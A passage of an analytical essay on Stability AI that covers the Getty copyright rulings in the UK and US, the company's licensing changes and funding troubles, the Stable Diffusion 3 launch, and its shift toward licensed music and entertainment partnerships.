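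Stability AI's first defense was that an "article" has to be a physical object, which a downloaded file is not. The High Court of Justice rejected this. The 1988 copyright act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying. Justice Smith reasoned that Parliament could not have meant authors to lose protection once storage moved to the cloud.

The second defense succeeded. Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. Both sides relied on an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip had held copied data from a video game for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy only during that time. Smith found that the weights had never held Getty's pictures, even briefly. They had changed as the network processed the pictures, but were "purely the product of the patterns and features" it had learned. She held that using infringing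 copies to make something does not make the product an infringing copy.

This ruling is narrow. Getty had accepted that the weights did not contain its works and offered no evidence that the model had memorized any of them, so the judge did not have to decide what would follow if it had. Another claimant who could show that a model reproduces a particular photograph might argue that the weights do contain a copy, and this judgment would not directly rule out that argument.

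She also said what she would have found if she had accepted Getty's reading of the law. Stability AI would have been liable for openly releasing version 2 and SDXL, because it was responsible for distributing them on Hugging Face and knew enough about the training data. People in Britain had downloaded these models many times, "perhaps running into millions", and the downloads would have counted as imports. The company would not have been liable for version 1, which its research partners had put online. Its hosted service would not have infringed either, because the model stayed on servers abroad and users received only pictures.

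### Watermarks and the appeal

Getty puts a watermark with its name or the iStock brand across the preview pictures on its websites. Stable Diffusion was trained on so many of these pictures that it sometimes drew similar watermarks on new images. Smith found that iStock watermarks from version 1 infringed trademarks where people had used that version through Stability AI's own services, and that Getty watermarks from version 2 also infringed.

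These findings rest on three example pictures, including one of spaceships and one of a Japanese temple garden. The judge wrote that it was impossible to know how often such watermarks had appeared in real life, and she found no evidence that anyone in Britain had generated one with SDXL. She rejected the claim that the watermarks had damaged Getty's reputation and refused additional damages. She described the findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

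In December 2025 the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. No court had considered the question before, and she described it as one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trademark findings because its main objections were to her reading of the evidence.

The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the Court of Appeal hearing in the week of 9 November 2026. No judgment had appeared by early December. If Getty wins, the judge's alternative findings would give it most of what it needs to prove liability for version 2 and SDXL. Britain would still have no ruling on training done there, because Getty dropped that claim.

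### The American cases

Smith said that Getty might be able to pursue a broader case in the place where the training happened. Getty is trying to do this in California, where most of its claims survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling allows Getty to continue collecting evidence, but it does not establish that Stability AI broke the law.

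The artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is older and has gone further. In January 2023, cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, the image service Midjourney, and the online art community DeviantArt. Runway is now a defendant too. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the copyright claims to proceed, including the theory that the model itself contains copies of the artists' works. He noted Mostaque's remark that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them.

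Mostaque's remark goes well beyond the blog's line about compression. On the evidence of the company's own expert in London, it cannot be literally true, because a file that size has no room for all the pictures. But in 2024 the artists needed only a plausible allegation, not proof, and his boast as chief executive helped them make one.

Judge Orrick has twice postponed the hearing in that case on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a wider group and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he moved it from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 and then, in an order of 28 September, to 29 September 2027. Stability AI opposed the latest delay. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant more extensions. He has not set a trial date.

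A third suit was filed in July 2026. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission to train image generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

No American court has yet decided whether Stability AI's training was fair use. The closest recent appeal concerned Ross Intelligence, a startup that trained a legal research service on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reported that the court upheld a finding of infringement on 29 September. The ruling offers some encouragement to the plaintiffs suing Stability AI, but the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw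 Content Fight*). The Third Circuit's decisions also do not bind courts in California.

### What the company told different audiences

Stability AI disclosed more about its training data in court than in its announcements. The model cards for SDXL, the technical summaries published with the weights, no longer explained how the company had trained the model. Both sides agreed in the High Court of Justice that every version in the case, including SDXL, had been trained on parts of LAION-5B. The company admitted that the English-captioned part of LAION-5B contained about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites. It did not admit that the models had been trained on all of them, since filters might have removed some, and the judge declined to estimate how many remained.

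Internal messages quoted in the judgment show that staff expected a copyright dispute before the first release. In June 2022 Mostaque and others discussed removing watermarks from the dataset. They thought that, depending on "the PR/legal fight", they might be able to train only on public domain data. They predicted that once people saw the model as a threat to their livelihoods, they would object to unpaid use of their work, and that there would be "a ton of noise" whether or not the company was acting legally.

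Two months later, in the public release post, Stability AI asked users to behave in an "ethical, moral, and legal manner". It did not mention the rights of the people whose pictures were in the training data, or the dispute that the company itself expected. It is not surprising that a company would leave its legal worries out of a launch announcement.

In February 2023, Stability AI employee Joe Penna wrote in an email that every model then in development, including SDXL, was "not releasable". He listed copyright as one of the reasons, citing replicated logos and artworks. In July, however, Brooks told the Senate that models help users create "new and unseen content", and he treated lookalike pictures as a defect that better data could reduce. The company released SDXL 1.0 two weeks later. It may well have fixed the worst problems between the email and the testimony, but Brooks gave the senators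 no measurements of how often its models copied.

Stability AI published the second Senate statement on its website, so a reader who looked for the fair use argument could find it there. But none of the twenty posts on the company's news page from mid-2024 to mid-2025 was about the copyright suits, although the London trial opened in June 2025.

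## Changes of license, leadership and message

In October 2022, two months after releasing Stable Diffusion to the public, the company announced $101 million in funding. In the announcement, Stability AI (2022) called itself "the world's first community-driven, open-source artificial intelligence (AI) company" and used "open" or "open-source" eight times, counting the headline. Two of the lead investors, the New York hedge fund Coatue and the venture capital firm Lightspeed, praised this openness in the same post. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) reported in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* that the deal valued the company at $1 billion, weeks after smaller investors had valued it at $100 million.

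The term "open-source" was already loose, because the OpenRAIL-M license forbade some uses. But the license let anyone build a business on the model without paying, which left the company with large computing bills and few ways to charge for its best-known work. The company tried selling consumer products and access to models on its own servers, with little success.

Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS, owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave* summarized an internal forecast from October 2023 that Forbes had obtained. Stability AI expected to spend $99 million on computing that year. It had underpaid Amazon's July bill by $1 million and did not plan to pay the $7 million August bill by the end of October. For 2024 it hoped to earn $139 million by reselling computing power, about 98 percent of its projected revenue, and roughly $3 million from everything else, including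 its models.

### Charging for commercial use

In December 2023 Stability AI introduced a paid membership. Its newer core models stayed free for personal use and research, but professionals paid $20 a month to use them commercially, and large companies negotiated a price. The company said the fees would play "a pivotal role" in funding research on future models. Mostaque told VentureBeat that existing usage would not change (*How is Stability AI going to make money*). Older models could keep their earlier licenses.

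The fees alone could hardly have solved the money problem. To cover its 2023 computing costs, the company would have needed 412,500 professional members at $20 a month, about twice the number of developers it had counted for Stable Diffusion in October 2022. Any substantial revenue would have had to come from enterprise contracts.

The free license that accompanied the membership, dated 6 December (Stability AI, 2023), ruled out "any production use" and barred people from offering the model to others through a hosted service. ETCentric's *Stability AI Is Offering Paid Membership for Commercial Users* (2023) noted a debate on Reddit and elsewhere about whether paid programs could still count as open source. Under the strict definition, they could not. In the membership post, the company described its technology as "open and free for personal and research use", which was more accurate than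 its 2022 slogan.

### Mostaque leaves and new investors arrive

Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board in March 2024. Stability AI wrote that he was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI" and quoted him saying it was time to ensure AI "remains open and decentralised". He told Mathews and Garfinkle that running a startup was hard and there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business".

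The company's post left out a long dispute with its investors. According to Mathews and Garfinkle, Lightspeed had questioned the company's cash position and found that some figures did not match earlier discussions. Coatue gave up its board seat in early October 2023 and later that month sent a letter calling for Mostaque to step down and for the company to explore a sale. Former employees described a business with little structure or strategy. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, also reported waves of senior departures and early talks with possible buyers.

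Mostaque said he held most of the voting power and that nobody could remove him. That may be true, but the company still had cloud bills to pay, and raising money would have been hard while a major investor was calling for his resignation. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* summarized Forbes' account that he left only after his backers united against him. His interest in decentralized AI may have been sincere, but it better explains what he wanted to do next than why he left when he did.

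The board temporarily put Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, in charge. The company reportedly lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million, and owed cloud providers nearly $100 million (The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*).

On 25 June Stability AI (2024) announced a rescue by a group that included former Facebook president Sean Parker and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Coatue and Lightspeed invested again now that Mostaque was gone. The company did not disclose the amount, which Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024) put at about $80 million. Complete Music Update (2024) relayed a report that suppliers had also agreed to forgive about $100 million in debts and $300 million in future obligations, relief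 that was probably worth more than the new cash.

Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run the film effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. Akkaraju promised to "continue to release the most cutting-edge open models for the community", and also spoke of combining generative AI with "studio content". Parker said he was committed to the company's open-source principles.

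By December 2024, Akkaraju was reporting triple-digit growth and no remaining debt (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). The growth figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the company could have doubled its early-2024 revenue and still been small.

### The launch of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

The interim leaders had released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June, less than two weeks before the rescue. Stability AI's launch post called it the company's most advanced open image model and "suitably sized to become the next standard". The company claimed to have improved hands and faces, and described its commitment to open generative AI as "unwavering". The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) suggested that the company was probably holding back its most powerful model because it needed to make money.

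Users quickly found that the model struggled with human bodies. They posted pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and some asked whether the release was a joke (404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*). Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* described people with three legs and arms that merged into legs. One user quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) got about one decent picture in twenty attempts. Annoyed users chose these examples, so they do not give a failure rate, but the company later acknowledged the problem.

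#### Did filtering cause the distorted bodies?

Many users blamed the removal of adult content from the training data. The company had confirmed in its Stable Diffusion 3 paper that it filtered out sexually explicit images before training. Justin Maier, the head of the model-sharing site Civitai, argued that the company was accepting worse anatomy to protect itself from liability. The users' explanation was plausible because Stability AI had admitted in 2022 that its filter for version 2 removed many ordinary pictures of people.

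Filtering may not be the cause, though. Maier had earlier said that filtering also harmed SDXL's rendering of bodies, yet many users considered the new model worse than its predecessors. If he was right, filtering alone does not explain the decline unless the new filter was much stricter. Some users got better pictures by listing adult terms among the things they did not want, but this doesn't show what the training data lacked. 404 Media's reporter wrote that he did not know whether filtering was to blame, and the company did not answer his request for comment.

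In its July *License Update*, Stability AI blamed the model's faults on "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". A strict filter could have made such poses rare, but so could the original choice of pictures. Finding out whether the filter was responsible would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with the filter and one without. The company also wrote that the model had mostly beaten SDXL in its tests before release, so those tests either missed the distorted bodies or gave them little weight.

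#### The objections to the license

The launch terms required a Creator license for commercial use, which started at $20 a month. A company could buy it only if its yearly revenue and the investment it had raised were each below $1 million and it had fewer than a million monthly users. Companies that didn't qualify needed an Enterprise license.

On 17 June Civitai temporarily banned the model and any others trained on pictures it had generated. Maier feared that the license gave Stability AI too much power over other people's models, and that a future owner of the struggling company might demand fees or removals. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, objected that people who fine-tuned the model would not own the result.

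The December 2023 version of the non-commercial license partly supports Maier's worry. It treats any model derived from a Stability AI model's output as a "Derivative Work" and requires users to delete such works if the license ends. Keirsey's objection is weaker against that text because users own the derivative works they make, though owning a model is of little use to someone who may have to delete it.

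In late June, Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, founded the Open Model Initiative to support openly licensed alternatives. The company announced the rescue on 25 June without mentioning any of the complaints, and said that Stable Diffusion 3 had topped the download charts with more than two million downloads.

#### The July revision and version 3.5

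Within days, the company announced "We fixed the License" in *License Update* and admitted that the model had fallen short of the community's expectations. The new Community License made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million. It set no limit on the number of images, and the company promised never to ask users to delete their images or fine-tuned models if they followed the terms.

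The license, which Stability AI (2024) dated 5 July, is stricter than the post. When a commercial user's annual revenue passes $1 million, "any licenses granted" end, and Stability AI may refuse to grant an Enterprise license. Users must delete the model and anything derived from it when their license ends. If the license is read literally, a startup that grew past the limit could lose its fine-tuned models if it failed to reach a deal. The revision improved the terms for hobbyists and small businesses, but it only partly removed the danger that Maier had described.

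| Terms | Who could use the model free | Who paid | Main prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M, August 2022 | Anyone, including businesses | Nobody | Listed harmful uses |
| Non-commercial license and membership, December 2023 | Researchers and personal users | Commercial users, from $20 a month | Under the free license: production use and hosted services for others |
| Creator license, June 2024 | Nobody; non-commercial users had a separate free license | Small companies, from $20 a month; larger ones needed an Enterprise license | Use by companies above the size limits |
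| Community License, July 2024 | Researchers, personal users, and businesses with revenue up to $1 million | Commercial users above that limit | Breaches of the use policy; training rival foundation models |

The ban on training rival models covers the images the model generates as well as its weights. The license also requires users to follow the company's acceptable use policy, which the company can change at any time. In July 2025 the company added to that policy the ban on explicit content that led Civitai to withdraw its models. A user who had accepted the license a year earlier could therefore face new restrictions without a change to the license itself.

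*License Update* also said the company aimed to release a "much improved" model "in the coming weeks". Stable Diffusion 3.5 arrived more than fifteen weeks later, on 22 October (SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024)). Stability AI then wrote that it had taken its time "instead of a quick fix", although in July it had promised roughly that. It repeated that the June model had disappointed users but did not explain what had gone wrong. The new release was still a substantial answer to the critics, since it included the Large model and came under the more generous license.

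### Music, games and advertising

In 2025 the company increasingly sought partners among businesses that own creative work. On 30 October it announced an alliance with Universal Music Group to develop professional music tools with "responsibly trained generative AI" (Music Business Worldwide's *UMG strikes strategic alliance with Stability AI*). The previous post on Stability AI's blog announced a partnership with the game publisher Electronic Arts. In November Stability AI (2025) added Warner Music Group as a partner and promised tools built on "ethically trained models". The advertising group WPP became a partner and an investor.

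Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of four music and sound models, on 20 May 2026. The two small models have 459 million parameters each and can generate up to two minutes of audio. The Medium model has 1.4 billion parameters and can generate tracks of more than six minutes, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*. Anyone can download these three models. The Large model has 2.7 billion parameters and is available only to customers who pay for online access or enterprise customers who run it themselves.

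The downloadable models are a big improvement on Stable Audio Open, the company's 2024 release, which could make only 47 seconds of sound (eWeek's *Stability AI Releases Stable Audio 3.0 for Longer AI Songs*). The company also published the training code for the new models, which it had not done for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Stability AI says it trained all four on "fully licensed data". This includes Creative Commons recordings, which their makers offer for reuse under set conditions, so the company did not necessarily pay for all of it. It warned that other open music models either restrict commercial use or carry the risks of unlicensed training data. The point about commercial use is a little generous to Stable Audio, because the Community License also restricts it above $1 million in revenue.

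The second half is hard to reconcile with the company's position on images. In the pending copyright suits, Stability AI defends unlicensed training as lawful, but in music it presents the legal risk of such training as a reason to choose its products. It also offers enterprise customers indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal costs. The company may believe it will win in court and still recognize that customers would rather avoid a lawsuit. The record companies probably also required licensed data as a condition of working with it.

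### From open-source company to creative partner

In August 2026 Stability AI announced another $76 million from investors including Electronic Arts and the three major music groups, Sony, Universal and Warner. This brought funding under Akkaraju to $232 million, including convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Coatue invested again, and its co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board.

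The company now called itself "the leader in purpose-built AI products" for people who work in music, games and entertainment. In the 2022 post, it had promised open models for consumers and businesses and presented its work as a benefit to humanity. In the 2026 post, it used "open" only once, describing Stable Audio 3.0 as a family of "open-weight" models even though the largest is not open-weight. The term is still more accurate for what the company releases than "open-source" was in 2022. In December 2026, Stability AI offered an "enterprise-ready creative partner" on its homepage.

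Coatue's message also changed. In 2022 one of its partners praised the power of open-source AI to unlock creativity. Four years later Laffont praised Stability AI for working alongside "artists, studios, and rights holders", a group that includes some of the people most likely to object to how the first models were trained.

For image and language models, the evidence mostly suggests that Stability AI gave up on openness. In May 2026, the European Open Source AI Index still listed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from October 2024, as the latest version. The company seems to have released no new open base model for images since the 3.5 family, and no open language model since Stable LM 2 12B in April 2024.

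A more charitable reading is that the company limited open releases to its smaller models and kept the largest for paying customers. Stable Audio 3.0 and the launch of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium fit this reading, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not, because the company released its Large version openly under Akkaraju's leadership. The license terms did not become steadily stricter either, since the July 2024 terms were more favorable to small businesses than the ones they replaced.

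The clearer division is between types of media. In audio, Akkaraju has largely kept his promise of cutting-edge open models, apart from the Large version, but the company has not released a new open base model in more than two years for images, the field it became known for.
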